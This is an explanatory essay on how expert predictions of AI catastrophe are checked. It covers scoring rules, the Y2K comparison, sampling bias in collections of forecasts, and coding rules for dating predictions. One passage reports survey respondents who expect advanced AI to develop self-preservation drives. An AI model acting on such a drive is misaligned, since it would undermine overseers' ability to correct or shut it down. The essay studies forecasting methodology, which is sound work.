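# How expert predictions about AI risk are checked when they cannot be tested directly

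## What makes a prediction about AI risk untestable

AI researchers, professional forecasters and heads of technology companies publish estimates of how likely artificial intelligence is to cause a catastrophe, in the extreme case human extinction. Some give a probability by a certain year. Others name a date for a dangerous capability, or warn of harm without giving a number. In conversation, people often call the probability P(doom), frequently without giving a date or defining doom. Anyone who has to act on such an estimate will want to know how good it is, but the usual test, waiting to compare the forecast with what happens, mostly doesn't work here.

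In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity. According to the summary that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute, the median AI expert gave a 3% probability that AI would drive humanity extinct, or reduce it to fewer than 5,000 people, by 2100. The median superforecaster (a person chosen for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments) gave 0.38%. The first estimate is about eight times the second, so they cannot both be good. Hadshar expects it to take many decades to find out which is better, and even that may be optimistic.

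### The obstacles

The most obvious obstacle is the long wait for an answer. A forecasting question resolves when someone decides, under criteria fixed in advance, whether the event happened. A question about whether an event will happen by 2100 cannot resolve "no" before then. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) describe the problem this creates for designers of forecasting tournaments. Questions that resolve soon and cleanly may have little to do with the long-run danger, while those that matter most to policy may take decades to resolve, by which time it may be too late to act.

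Waiting for the outcome is a better test of forecasters when the event recurs. A weather forecaster announces a 30% chance of rain on many days a year, and anyone can count how many of those days were wet. Humanity can go extinct at most once. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study that language models drafted and RAND staff checked and revised, makes the same point about artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that does most economically valuable work at human level or better). According to the study, AGI's arrival is a one-time event, so nobody has a set of past forecasts of it with known outcomes.

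Extinction would also leave nobody to score the forecasts. Anyone who scores an extinction forecast will therefore be scoring it against the outcome "did not happen", so the lowest probability will get the best score, and 0% a perfect one, whatever the true risk was. The tournament's threshold of 5,000 survivors leaves a small chance that someone could check the result, though a forecasting institute probably wouldn't survive to do it.

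Many estimates are also conditional. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to forecast again, assuming that AGI had arrived by 2070. Among those who answered, the experts' median forecast for extinction by 2100 was 6%, compared with 2% without the assumption, and the superforecasters' was 1%, compared with 0.225%. If AGI does not arrive by 2070, events cannot show whether 6% or 1% was the better conditional forecast.

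Ambiguous wording can also make a prediction untestable. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) found phrases such as "within thirty years", which may mean a range or an end date, and an "Omega point" due in 2040, which a reader can identify only by studying the source. Even careful definitions can leave room for dispute. The organisers of the 2022 tournament counted as AGI either cheap AI that fully substitutes for human labour or a "comparably profound transformation", and two fair-minded judges could disagree about whether a change met the second criterion. Definitions also differ between forecasts. The philosopher Toby Ord's well-known 10% estimate is for the destruction of humanity's long-term potential by 2120. A world of billions of people with no prospects could meet Ord's definition but be nowhere near the tournament's population threshold.

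### Warnings that may prevent their own fulfilment

A prediction of harm can also change the outcome. If people heed the warning and take precautions, and the harm doesn't occur, the precautions may have worked or there may never have been much danger. The outcome alone can't show which explanation is right. According to Sarma and colleagues, AGI forecasts in general affect the development they describe, because they influence funding and regulation. A prediction can also help make itself come true. Chip makers planned around Moore's law, and Gordon Moore himself thought it became more or less self-fulfilling.

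The year-2000 computer bug is the standard example. Programmers had long stored years as two digits, so a machine might read 2000 as 1900. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, in *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, called the problem a "worldwide collective crisis". Scientific American put the cost of repairs at more than $100 billion in the United States and more than $250 billion worldwide. Little happened when the date arrived. The committee subtitled its final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), "Crisis Averted".

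The Australian economist John Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, concluded that most of the money spent on Y2K had been unproductive or at least misdirected. His main argument is the right kind for this problem. If the precautions prevented the harm, places that took few precautions should have suffered, but Quiggin (2005) wrote in *Mini Y2K on the way* that countries that did almost nothing were unaffected. 1999 had also passed without serious incidents, although the consultancy Gartner had suggested that around 30% of failures would occur before 2000, as computers began to handle later dates. According to *Y2K*, Quiggin's retrospective twenty-five years on, the sceptics took this as grounds to predict that little would go wrong even for the unprepared.

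The comparison is less clear than it looks. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* argues that suppliers sent software patches around the world, so South Korea and Russia, which did little themselves, benefited from other people's work. The outcome is also disputed. Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the committee, said when he disbanded it that the press had underreported trouble abroad because many of those affected were too embarrassed to mention it (Deseret News, *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*). Neither Bennett, who had led the warnings, nor Quiggin, who had publicly mocked them, is a neutral witness. Quiggin also notes that almost no serious peer-reviewed research ever weighed the costs and benefits.

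The prediction that the year-2000 bug would cause general collapse, including in unprepared countries, looks refuted. It is still unclear whether large organisations with date-critical systems would have had expensive failures without the repairs, and Quiggin agrees that such systems needed fixing. Some countries prepared badly for the bug, so their outcomes could be compared with those of countries that prepared well. If precautions prevented a global AI catastrophe, no such comparison would be possible, because every country would have been spared.

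### Untestable for now, in part, or altogether

Some of these obstacles only delay a test. The futurist Ray Kurzweil's prediction that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029 has a date and an observable event, so once someone sets the rules of the test, anyone can check the prediction when the date arrives. A forecast of human extinction can also be checked later, but only if people survive to check it.

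Other claims can be tested in part. The Gartner figure was one such testable part, a prediction of what 1999 should look like if the larger fear was sound. Karger and colleagues propose creating such parts deliberately, as clusters of early-warning indicators. For a scenario in which AI badly disrupts white-collar employment by about 2040, experts in 2015 nominated three early signs, aiming for signs that correlate strongly with the final outcome and weakly with each other. The 2022 tournament also included short-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 38 of them had resolved by mid-2025, and that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. A failed indicator is evidence against the larger claim only to the extent that the link between them is sound, and people who disagree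 about the risk often disagree about the link.

Statements in a third group are compatible with any observation. FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report* (1999) reprints a June 1998 remark by Senator Bennett that he did not know whether the bug would be a bump in the road or trigger a major worldwide recession. The remark was honest, but nothing that happened in January 2000 could have contradicted it. Armstrong and Sotala define a prediction as something that constrains what one expects of the future, and by that standard Bennett had barely made one. Their example from AI is the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room argument, that a program could handle symbols without understanding them. On some versions of the argument, even a machine that behaved flawlessly like a human would not count against it. A warning that AI "could" end in disaster, with no date, probability or mechanism, is untestable for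 the same reason.

### Scoring a probability

A 3% forecast of extinction is compatible with both extinction and survival, but a collection of probability forecasts can fail a test of calibration, which is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster gives 10% to each of a hundred separate events, about ten of them should happen. If forty do, the forecaster was badly calibrated, although none of the forty events would show this alone.

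The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, averaged over all forecasts:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and N is the number of forecasts. Lower scores are better. A 10% forecast scores (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 if the event does not happen and (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 if it does. A forecaster who gives 10% to each of a hundred events, ten of which happen, averages 0.09. Forecasting 50% every time would score 0.25.

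A columnist in Communications of the ACM recalled computing experts who had put the chance of a year-2000 catastrophe at "only" 10%. No catastrophe came, so their forecast gets a squared-error score of 0.01, where lower is better. A forecast of 1% would have scored 0.0001. Neither score can be used to tell whether the real chance was 10%, 1% or something else, because the event could only happen or not happen, and an event with a 10% chance fails to happen nine times in ten.

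The algebra shows how little one case can tell. If the true chance is q and the forecaster says p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term measures the error in the forecast probability. It is zero only when p equals q, so forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper. The second term is luck. If the true risk of extinction is 3%, a forecast of 0.38% receives an average penalty of about 0.0007 for the error, while the luck term is about 0.029, some forty times as large.

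For the same reason, humanity's survival to 2100 would be only weak evidence for the superforecasters over the experts in the tournament. The experts gave humanity a 97% chance of reaching 2100, and the superforecasters gave it 99.62%. Someone who began undecided between the two groups and then saw humanity survive should shift the odds towards the superforecasters by a factor of 0.9962/0.97, or about 1.03. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take survival on 113 independent planets.

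In measurement theory, reliability is the degree to which repeated or independent measurements give the same result. An expert who says 3% in March and again in September is reliable, as are two readers who extract the same figure from the same interview. Validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is meant to capture, which here is the actual risk. An estimate that stays at 3% may still have no validity. The most convincing evidence of validity is agreement with an independent outcome, known as criterion validity. Weather forecasts have plenty of this evidence. There is no outcome yet to compare extinction estimates with, and if extinction happened, nobody would be left to make the comparison.

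### Why expertise is weak evidence here

In many fields, people trust experts without checking their scores. Whether this is wise depends on the task. Armstrong and Sotala listed the features that go with good and poor expert performance, drawing on two earlier studies of expert judgment, by Shanteau (1992) and by Kahneman and Klein (2009).

| Experts tend to do well | Experts tend to do poorly |
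|---|---|
| The material stays the same | The material changes |
| Decisions concern things | Decisions concern behaviour |
| Experts agree on what they are looking at | Experts disagree on it |
| The problem is fairly predictable | The problem is less predictable |
| People expect some errors | People expect few errors |
| The task repeats | The task is unique |
| Feedback is available | Feedback is unavailable |
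| Objective analysis is possible | Only subjective analysis is possible |
| The problem breaks into parts | The problem does not break into parts |
| Decision aids are common | Decision aids are rare |

They applied the list to forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive and found only one feature that clearly favours good predictions, which is that people expect and allow errors. In their database of 95 such forecasts, experts' predictions were indistinguishable from amateurs'. Estimates of extinction seem to do no better against the list, because the event is unique, it depends on the behaviour of machines that nobody has built, and experts disagree about what to look at.

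Feedback matters most, because expert judgment is best when events confirm or contradict a guess at once and gets much worse when the answer comes late or never. Skewed feedback may also mislead. The columnist in Communications of the ACM suggested that year-2000 consultants were gloomy because clients call in a consultant only when something is already badly wrong. Without any feedback, opinions may also harden. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of paid argument in the 2022 tournament moved neither side much, and that those most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short. They suggest this pattern is consistent with people looking for confirming evidence when they are less likely to be embarrassed by the result. The pattern does not show which side was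 doing this.

An expert can make a prediction somewhat easier to assess by breaking it into parts. Hadshar cites an estimate by the researcher Joseph Carlsmith that multiplies four probabilities (65%, 80%, 40% and 65%) to reach about 14% for a high-impact failure of AI control by 2070. A critic can then say which factor looks wrong, although each factor is still a judgment that nobody has scored. Sarma and colleagues point out that AI researchers know the field but aren't trained forecasters, while superforecasters are skilled at forecasting but don't know the field, and there is no evidence yet on how to weight the two groups. An expert's estimate is still some evidence, since people who build these systems know things that others do not, but expertise alone is no substitute for a record of scored predictions.

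### The steps of a review

Reviewers collect statements, keeping the original words, date and context, and extract from each a claim that someone could check. They code each claim by assigning it to fixed categories or values under written rules. Ideally, two coders work separately so that they can measure reliability by how often they agree. Reviewers then grade the claims that have come due by how far each came true, often without criteria fixed in advance. They use these grades, along with indirect signs such as consistency and quality of reasoning, to infer how much trust the ungraded claims deserve. This inference is the least secure step, because a forecaster who is well calibrated on next year's test scores may be badly calibrated on the end of the century.

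## Where the statements come from and whose are missing

Reviewers can grade only the forecasts they find, so they miss experts who have no opinion about AI catastrophe or whose opinion seems too dull to publish. They draw mostly on four kinds of source, each of which leaves out different people and information.

| Source | Who gets in | The question | What gets lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteered public statements | People with something to say, if the collector comes across them | Usually none: speakers choose the topic, date and wording | Views that nobody published |
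| Interviews | People the interviewer approaches, if they agree | Open questions, with follow-ups that vary | Comparability between one conversation and the next |
| Surveys | People on the mailing list who reply | The same fixed questions for everyone | The reasoning, and the views of those who ignored the email |
| Informal lists of P(doom) values | Mostly well-known people who have given a number | Different questions on different occasions | Date, condition and definition |

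### Volunteered statements

Armstrong and Sotala compared experts with amateurs mainly using statements that people had volunteered. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, had commissioned two people to gather the 95 predictions in the comparison. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, later cleaned the collection, and its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes the changes.

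AI Impacts removed the medians of large surveys, because a median of many answers is a different kind of thing from one person's prediction. It also removed duplicates from different sources, repeat predictions by the same person within ten years, entries that did not seem to be about general AI, and some entries whose collection looked biased in a way it could not correct. It then added predictions it knew of that the collectors had missed, bringing the total to 65. The deleted rows are kept on a separate sheet, most of them with a reason, so anyone who disagrees can put them back.

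Cleaning the dataset hardly changed the typical predicted date. Armstrong and Sotala had turned each statement into a single median year. After the cleaning, the mean of those years moved from 2040 to 2046, while their median stayed at 2030. AI Impacts did not re-evaluate Armstrong and Sotala's other findings on the smaller dataset, partly because many of them are matters of judgment, so the finding that experts' predictions look like amateurs' is still based on the uncleaned set of 95 statements.

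Cleaning also cannot restore predictions that nobody found. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, sorted the 65 by origin. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from a single series of interviews that Alexander Kruel, a transhumanist, conducted in 2011 and 2012. These three groups supply 46 of the 65. (Muehlhauser counts 29 others, but only 19 are left.)

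The searchers' ties to some of their sources are a little uncomfortable. MIRI's contractors searched for the statements, MIRI had created the forum where most of Kruel's interviews appeared, and one of the 1990s futurists, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had co-founded MIRI. Muehlhauser suspects that people with contacts in machine learning would have found a fairly different set of statements.

He also points out that most early AI papers said nothing about the pace of progress, and that sceptics may have had less reason to write about it than optimists. A 1972 survey gives some idea of the views missing from the quotations. Of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, 42% expected adult human-level intelligence to take more than fifty years, and only 27% expected it within twenty.

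AI Impacts tried to measure the bias by comparing seven sets of survey or interview answers with public statements by similar people. It expected people who volunteer a prediction to have exciting things to say or strong agendas more often than people who answer a survey. Three sets of answers gave median dates 7, 11 and 23 years later than the statements, and one gave a date two years earlier. The other three fell within ranges of statement dates too wide to show much either way (2033 to 2062 in one case). The four clear differences average just under ten years later, which fits AI Impacts' summary that surveys give dates about a decade later than statements.

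AI Impacts warns that this estimate is rough. It had looked only briefly at who took the surveys, the dataset has very few people from outside AI and futurism, and Kruel's interviews appear on both sides of the comparison. Another flaw probably makes the gap between public statements and surveys look smaller than it is. Someone who says in public that AI will exist by 2060 may privately expect it by 2030, but a reader can record only 2060. Surveys more often ask for the date by which the person thinks AI is as likely as not to exist. Correcting for this difference would make the dates in the public statements even earlier.

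The direction of the bias is plausible, but its size is mostly guesswork. The choice of experts may matter more. Among statements made since 2000, the median predicted date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers.

### The forecast that Marvin Minsky denied

Some famous statements may never have been made. *Marvin Minsky*, a page in the unsigned online archive of failed forecasts Boys Who Cried AI, attributes a 1970 prediction to Minsky, a founder of the AI laboratory at MIT. He reportedly predicted that a machine would match an average person's general intelligence within three to eight years. The archive cites Life magazine as the source and counts the prediction as a miss, with a deadline of 1978.

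The quotation does appear in Darrach (1970), *Shaky, the first electronic person*, which reports that Minsky said it "with quiet certitude". Darrach then asked other researchers about the forecast. Many thought it somewhat wishful, and a common reply was "give us 15 years". Minsky's famous date was therefore at the early end of the forecasts in the original article, and people who repeat the quotation leave that out.

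Muehlhauser followed the story through several histories of AI. According to one, Minsky vehemently denied the statement as soon as he saw it in print. According to another, he wrote a long rebuttal. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, one of the heads of the robot project Darrach wrote about, complained that other quotations were imaginary or out of context. He also said the team had never demonstrated the robot to Darrach because they were changing computers at the time. Yet the article opens with Darrach following the robot down a corridor and watching it push a block off a platform. Darrach also misspelled the name of the robot, Shakey, and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

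Minsky may have made the 1970 forecast that Darrach attributed to him, but he denied it immediately, years before it could fail, which counts in his favour. He later recalled agreeing with his colleague John McCarthy that an intelligent system might take anywhere from four to four hundred years. That recollection is weaker evidence, because the earliest record Muehlhauser found of Minsky endorsing this view dates from 1981. A careful coder would record the forecast as "attributed by Darrach, denied by Minsky" and leave it out of Minsky's track record.

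Minsky was not a cautious forecaster. In 1967 he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. He published that prediction under his own name, so it can be used to grade him.

A genuine quotation can also mislead. Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. But in the same passage he expected people to keep the jobs where machines had the smallest advantage, including some manual work and face-to-face services. After reading the whole passage, Muehlhauser doubts that Simon was forecasting human-level AI.

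### Interviews

An interviewer can reach people who would never volunteer a prediction. Kruel questioned 37 experts, and AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* summarises their answers. Twenty gave full numerical answers about when human-level AI would arrive, and their median date for a 50% chance was 2035. Kruel also asked how likely "badly done AI" was to cause human extinction. AI Impacts reprints an arbitrary selection of answers from ten named people. Five of them put the probability at about 1% or less, and one of those five called the whole idea ludicrous. Pei Wang, also among the ten, thought it made little sense to speak of probability here.

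The choice of interviewees can also determine the result. For *Interviews on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims*, AI Impacts approached researchers it knew or knew of. Everyone it interviewed was already worried about AI risk and spent at least some working time on reducing it. AI Impacts acknowledges that such people have an incentive to see the evidence as strong. It presents the interviews as a case for the risk claims, which is fair, but averaging the interviewees' probabilities of extinction would be a mistake.

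In the largest set of interviews, Vael Gates talked to 97 machine-learning researchers in February and March 2022. Gates selected 92 of them from submissions to the 2021 NeurIPS and ICML, two major conferences in the field, and added five on recommendation. Only 41% had heard of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, so many would have been unlikely to appear in a collection of quotations about AI risk. They were also junior on the whole, and 38 were PhD students.

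The main findings need their denominators:

- Of all 97, 73 (75%) said at some point that very general AI would be built. Among those 73, 32% expected it within 50 years, 40% in 50 to 200 years and 18% later than that, while 28% gave a very wide range. Some people gave more than one answer, so the shares add up to more than 100%.
- Thirty of the 97 said at some point that it would never happen. Nine of those thirty also gave a date.
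- Asked about the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous, 95 people responded. Of these, 55 called the argument valid at some point.
- On whether they might work on alignment themselves, 55 people gave an answer and 13 were potentially interested. That is 24% of those who answered but only 13% of everyone interviewed. The higher figure flatters the result, because Gates tended to skip the question with people who had rejected the arguments.

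To get these counts, one of Gates's colleagues went through the transcripts and tagged common responses, without blinding. Gates helped and made occasional corrections but did not check all the tags. No second coder tagged the transcripts independently, so there is no measure of how reliable the tags are.

A tag records only that somebody said something at some point in a conversation, not how sure they were or whether they still thought so at the end. In the breakdown by research field, anyone who ever called the alignment argument valid counted as accepting it, which gives 55 of 95, a majority. But 58 people called it invalid at some point, so at least 18 said both. If a single "invalid" had counted as rejection instead, at most 37 of the 95, a minority, would have counted as accepting the argument.

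The conversation may also have changed the opinions it was meant to record. When Gates's team followed up with participants five or six months later, 51% said it had a lasting effect on their beliefs.

### Surveys

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) transcribed 42 of Gates's interviews, used the language model Claude to extract the main objections and counterarguments, and reworded the top nine as statements that respondents could agree or disagree with on a five-point scale. Every respondent saw the same wording, but a reason for doubt that did not come up in those 42 interviews, or that Claude did not extract, had little chance of appearing in the survey.

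Field found two clusters of belief. Some respondents saw future AI as a tool that people can switch off if it misbehaves, and they tended to think that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. Others expected advanced AI to develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation, and thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. The clusters are correlations among answers, and many respondents didn't fit neatly into either. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both. These views are compatible, since someone can think that a 5% chance of catastrophe is worrying and that an estimate of 50% is much too high.

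Field suggests that sceptics may disagree because they don't know the safety literature. One survey item covered "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals. According to the survey's abstract, only 21% had heard of it. In the results section, however, 21% is the share who knew the idea well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. People who knew it were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation (−0.23) accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers.

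It is also unclear whether reading about AI makes people worry about it, since people who already worry have more reason to read. Field had respondents read a short passage, usually a warning about advanced technology, and their views barely changed. This is some evidence that reading does not cause the worry, although a few paragraphs are a weak test of the effect of reading a whole literature.

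The sample is the larger problem. Field emailed 1,090 people, 111 answered, and 87 of those reached the last third of the survey. People interested in AI safety may have been more willing to reply. The safety researchers' answers differed greatly from everyone else's, but most of these researchers came from a single fellowship programme, the one that funded the survey. The published shares by occupation also fit a total of 86 people, not 111, which would make only about eight safety researchers.

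AI Impacts ran its latest survey of AI researchers in December 2024, with 1,580 respondents. According to the website Globaia, the survey's 10% risk figure has no end date. Converting it to a yearly risk or comparing it with a forecast for 2100 therefore requires assuming one.

### One row per person or one per statement

After collecting statements, a reviewer has to decide what counts as one forecast. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026), an unsigned web page, gives each public commitment its own row and lists 44 missed predictions by 30 people. Elon Musk has six, Yudkowsky has three, and seven others have two each. Musk therefore accounts for 14% of the rows, although he is only 3% of the people listed.

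The page can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because it excludes predictions that came true. If, for illustration, each of the 30 people had also made one prediction that came true, 44 of 74 statements would have failed, or 59%. The same forecasts would give 56% if each person's failure rate were averaged, and 100% if the measure were the share of people with at least one failed prediction.

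The main reason to merge rows is that some people forecast the same event repeatedly. Someone who predicts every January that human-level AI is a year away adds a miss each year, but each new miss reveals little more about their judgment. AI Impacts' ten-year rule handles this reasonably well because every row in its dataset concerns the same event. The rule would work badly for Musk's six forecasts, which cover self-driving cars, robotaxis and smarter-than-human AI.

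Merging a person's statements into one entry also hides changes of mind. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosion in science by 1978. By 1970, as Muehlhauser reports, he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years. Both predictions failed, but a reviewer needs both to see that Good was moving in the right direction. The simplest solution is to keep every statement, mark who made it, and report the failure rate both per statement and per person.

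### Lists of P(doom) values

Lists of P(doom) values usually have one row per person, often with little more than a name and a percentage. The campaign group PauseAI warns in its *List of p(doom) values* that people use different definitions and often give no time horizon. The list still puts individuals, survey means, superforecasters and the odds of dying at Russian roulette in a single ranking.

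Another online list had 39 names in autumn 2026. Going back to what some of those people were talking about gives the following.

| Name | Figure | Year of statement | What the figure was for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | 5–50% | 2011 | Extinction within about a year of human-level AI, if the AI is "badly done" |
| Toby Ord | 10% | 2020 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120 |
| Holden Karnofsky | 10–90% | 2022 | AI takeover, if transformative AI arrives very soon |
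| Paul Christiano | 50% | 2023 | Humanity irreversibly damaging its future within ten years of building powerful AI |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20%, or over 50% | 2024 | The lower figure is his all-things-considered view, the higher his own independent impression |
| Dario Amodei | 25% | 2025 | Things going "really, really badly" |
| Evan Hubinger | Over 10% | 2026 | Human extinction within a decade |

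No two of these rows measure the same thing. Karnofsky was saying that he had little sympathy for anyone whose odds of AI takeover were below 10% or above 90%, so his range isn't really an estimate. Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, told Kruel "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. The list dates his entry to May 2025, presumably when an editor looked it up, but TIME confirms that the interview took place in 2011. A reader would wrongly assume that Legg had seen the next fourteen years of progress when he answered.

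A few entries list numbers that were inferred from the speaker's words. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, is listed at "more than 0%" because he called the risk big enough to take seriously.

AI Impacts' *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk*, a draft table from December 2023, is a better model. It has 25 estimates by 15 people and a column for what each one is an estimate of. Three are from the researcher Adam Gleave: 60–70% for a significant risk of harm without any AI safety work, 30–40% with a middling amount, and 10–20% in the best case. A table with only one number per person would leave out two of these.

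The column also helps readers avoid seeing false trends. Christiano's 10% in the table, from 2019, was his estimate of how much worse the future is, on average, because of failures to align AI. That is an expected loss, not the chance of an event, so the 50% he gave in 2023 doesn't mean his alarm rose fivefold. He may well have become more worried, but the two figures can't show by how much.

Lists can also attribute a number to the wrong person. The forum post *P(doom) ranges from 10% to 99% depending on who you ask* lists Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, at about 10%. The list of 39 attributes a 10% estimate from Pichai's appearance on Lex Fridman's podcast to Fridman. These are probably the same estimate, and checking the transcript should settle whose it is. The two sources also give different ranges for the philosopher William MacAskill, 10–20% in the post and 1–10% on the list.

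Who appears on the list of 39 depends largely on fame. A live streamer and two technology journalists are on it. AI Impacts reprinted ten people's answers to Kruel, and none of those ten are listed, though half of them put the chance of extinction at about 1% or less. Anyone who rejects the question, as Pei Wang did, has no number to list. Objecting to such numbers does not always keep a person off the list, however. A note to *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, objects to assigning a P(doom), but Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the book, is listed at more than 95%.

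## Turning a quotation into a claim that can be coded

Before reviewers can grade a quotation about AI risk, someone usually has to decide what the speaker predicted, by when and how confidently, and record those decisions as categories, dates and numbers. Two careful readers may decide differently, and a mistake at this stage affects every result calculated from the data. One of the best-known findings about AI predictions, that experts' forecasts look just like amateurs', came from such a mistake.

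### Types and methods of prediction

Armstrong and Sotala sorted predictions about AI into four types of claim, and also by how the predictor reached them.

| Type | What the predictor claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline or outcome | AI will reach a milestone, usually by some date | A machine will pass the Turing test by 2000 |
| Scenario | If certain conditions hold, an outcome will follow | Human-level AI that is cheap to run and easy to copy will cause mass unemployment |
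| Plan | Anyone who carries out this plan will succeed | Scanning a human brain and simulating the scan will produce an AI |
| Issue or metastatement | Some or all approaches to AI face a problem, or the whole field has some feature | AIs in general will behave in certain potentially dangerous ways |

A claim's type determines what evidence would count against it. A timeline is wrong if its date passes without the event. A scenario is wrong only if its conditions hold and the predicted outcome doesn't follow. A plan can't be shown to fail until somebody tries it.

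Their database held 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave timelines. They analysed only the timelines and left the other types for later papers. The statistics therefore describe when people expected human-level AI to arrive. They have little bearing on whether anyone's warnings were sound, because most arguments that AI is dangerous belong to two of the other types, scenarios and issues.

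The scheme also lists six methods of prediction. A causal model works forward from known causes. A non-causal model extends a trend without explaining it, as people do with Moore's law. A forecaster taking the outside view collects similar cases and assumes the new one will follow the same pattern. The other three methods are philosophical argument, expert authority and non-expert authority.

A single prediction can use several methods. In arguing for a coming "Singularity", Ray Kurzweil groups computing with biological evolution (the outside view), builds a causal model on that comparison, takes Moore's law as an input and relies on his own reputation. "Expert authority" in this scheme describes how someone reached a prediction, so it applies to a journalist who passes on a professor's guess. A professor of AI who extrapolates hardware trends is using a non-causal model.

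### Extracting something checkable

Armstrong and Sotala try to reduce every statement to a claim about how AI will behave, even when its author had no test in mind. For example, the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that AI is impossible because a machine could not recognise the truth of its own Gödel sentence, a statement that a formal system can express but not prove. Armstrong and Sotala replace this with the weaker claim that self-reference will be a problem for advanced AI and that programmers will have to deal with it.

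The weaker claim is easier to check and more likely to be true, but Lucas did not make it. If programmers build a human-level AI after overcoming some difficulty with self-reference, Lucas will be wrong, but a reviewer who had entered only the weaker claim would credit him with a correct prediction. Armstrong and Sotala accept that authors may disagree with what a reviewer extracts, but they don't think this invalidates the method. That seems reasonable as long as reviewers keep the original words beside the claim in the dataset.

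They also warn against distorting a claim while extracting it. Schopenhauer's first trick for winning arguments was to stretch an opponent's claim until it was easy to attack, while keeping one's own narrow. A reviewer who dislikes warnings about AI could stretch each one until it is absurd, and a sympathetic reviewer could narrow it until it could hardly turn out wrong.

The speaker's name could be hidden from coders of risk statements, because a coder who knows that a remark is Eliezer Yudkowsky's may take it to predict extinction when it doesn't say so. Armstrong and Sotala recommend hiding the name for predictions by non-experts. Where that isn't possible, they suggest asking whether the same prediction would be more convincing from the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Unabomber.

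### Two rules for dating a prediction

To compare the 95 timelines, Armstrong went through them alone and reduced each to one year, which he called the "median" date for human-level AI. His rules were as follows:

- If the predictor gave a range, he took the midpoint, rounded down.
- If the predictor gave a year with a 50% probability, he took that year.
- If the entry combined several experts' opinions, he took the median expert's date.
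- If the predictor dated only partial AI or only superintelligence, he used that date without correcting it. The list had about as many of one as of the other, and few of either.

Coders had to use judgement to turn some phrases into dates. Suppose somebody said in 2010 that human-level AI would arrive "within thirty years". A coder could record either 2025, the midpoint of the range from 2010 to 2040, or 2040, the end of that range. The fifteen-year difference comes entirely from the coder's choice. For "during this century", also said in 2010, the same choice makes a difference of 45 years (2055 or 2100).

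The midpoint rule may have helped produce one of the paper's results, that predictors favour dates 16 to 25 years ahead. The rule halves the interval, so any prediction from "within 32 years" to "within 50 years" is coded as 16 to 25 years ahead. How much this matters depends on how many statements Armstrong read as ranges. A second coder could check this, because he put the data online.

AI Impacts used a different rule. For each statement, it recorded the earliest year by which the statement implies AI is more likely than not to exist, and the latest year by which it implies AI is less likely than not to exist. Either entry may be blank. The examples below apply both rules to short invented statements, all dated 2010.

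| Statement | Armstrong's "median" | Earliest year stated as more likely than not | Latest year stated as less likely than not |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Within thirty years" | 2025 or 2040 | 2040 | Blank |
| "In about 2045" | 2045 | 2045 | 2045 |
| "Not by 2080" | No rule for this | Blank | 2080 |
| "Obviously before 3000" | 2505 or 3000 | 3000 | Blank |

AI Impacts points out that people who say "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" probably don't mean dates fifty years apart, though the midpoint rule can code them that way. AI Impacts' own rule can also mislead, because it codes a date like the 3000 in the last row literally.

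For the 65 predictions left after cleaning, the median date is 2030 in Armstrong's coding. In AI Impacts' coding, it is 2037 for "more likely than not" and 2033 for "less likely than not". Both AI Impacts means are 2067, 21 years later than Armstrong's, but a few extremely late predictions account for much of that difference. Coding alone can therefore change the typical predicted date from this dataset by several years.

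Under both rules, the evidence counts against the "Maes-Garreau law", the claim that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of those fell within five years of the expected death. AI Impacts found a correlation of −0.017 between predictors' ages and how many years they expected to wait for AI. If people were fitting AI into their own lifetimes, older predictors should have expected clearly shorter waits.

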